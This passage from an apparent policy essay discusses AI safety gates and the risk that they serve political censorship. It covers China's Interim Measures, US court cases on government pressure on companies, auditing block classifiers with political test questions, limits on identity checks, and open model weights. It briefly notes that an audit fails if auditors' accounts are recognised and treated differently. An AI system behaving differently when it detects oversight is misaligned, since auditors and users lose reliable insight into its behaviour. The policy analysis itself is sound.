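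The Chinese rules show that a mandate that begins at deployment can widen to cover training if the legislature lets it. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a company comes under them by deploying. Once the rules apply, they also cover the training data, which must come from lawful sources, and the technical document calls for providers to inspect samples of it for forbidden content. The rules also show that a government can use gating tools for political censorship if it wants to, but they aren't evidence that gates against weapons tend to become political, because China censored the internet long before chatbots existed.

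In the United States, the First Amendment is the main legal obstacle. A law against criticising the government through a chatbot would almost certainly fail. Informal pressure is harder to stop, because a company may filter its own product as it likes and officials can privately encourage it to do so. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. But in Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month later, it ruled that people who said officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts could not sue, because they hadn't shown a strong enough link between the pressure and the harm to them. A chatbot user would have the same difficulty, especially if the filter weakened answers without any notice to the user.

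A mandate could make such misuse easier to detect by requiring companies to publish every category they block, tell users which category a request triggered, and show outside auditors the classifier's full instructions. The auditors could also send political questions and count the blocks. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for jailbreaks, no blocks in 3,000 questions would put the block rate for similar questions below about 0.1%. This test would work only if companies couldn't recognise the auditors' accounts and treat them differently. The US government's unpublished framework for frontier models offers no comparable protection.

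The law should also limit identity checks to restricted abilities. A virologist who wants restricted help may reasonably have to give a name, but someone asking about an election shouldn't. Under this limit, most conversations would never need to be linked to a verified person. A universal check, like the one in the GUARD Act, would link everyone's conversations to a verified identity, whatever the check's purpose.

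Competition also limits censorship. A user who gets an evasive answer from one company can ask another, or run an open model that no company or government can filter. Open models make gates less effective against attackers, but they also protect people when gates are misused for political ends. A broad ban on publishing weights would remove that protection. A ban limited to models with a listed ability, such as breaking into a power grid, would leave most of it in place, because models don't need such abilities to discuss politics.
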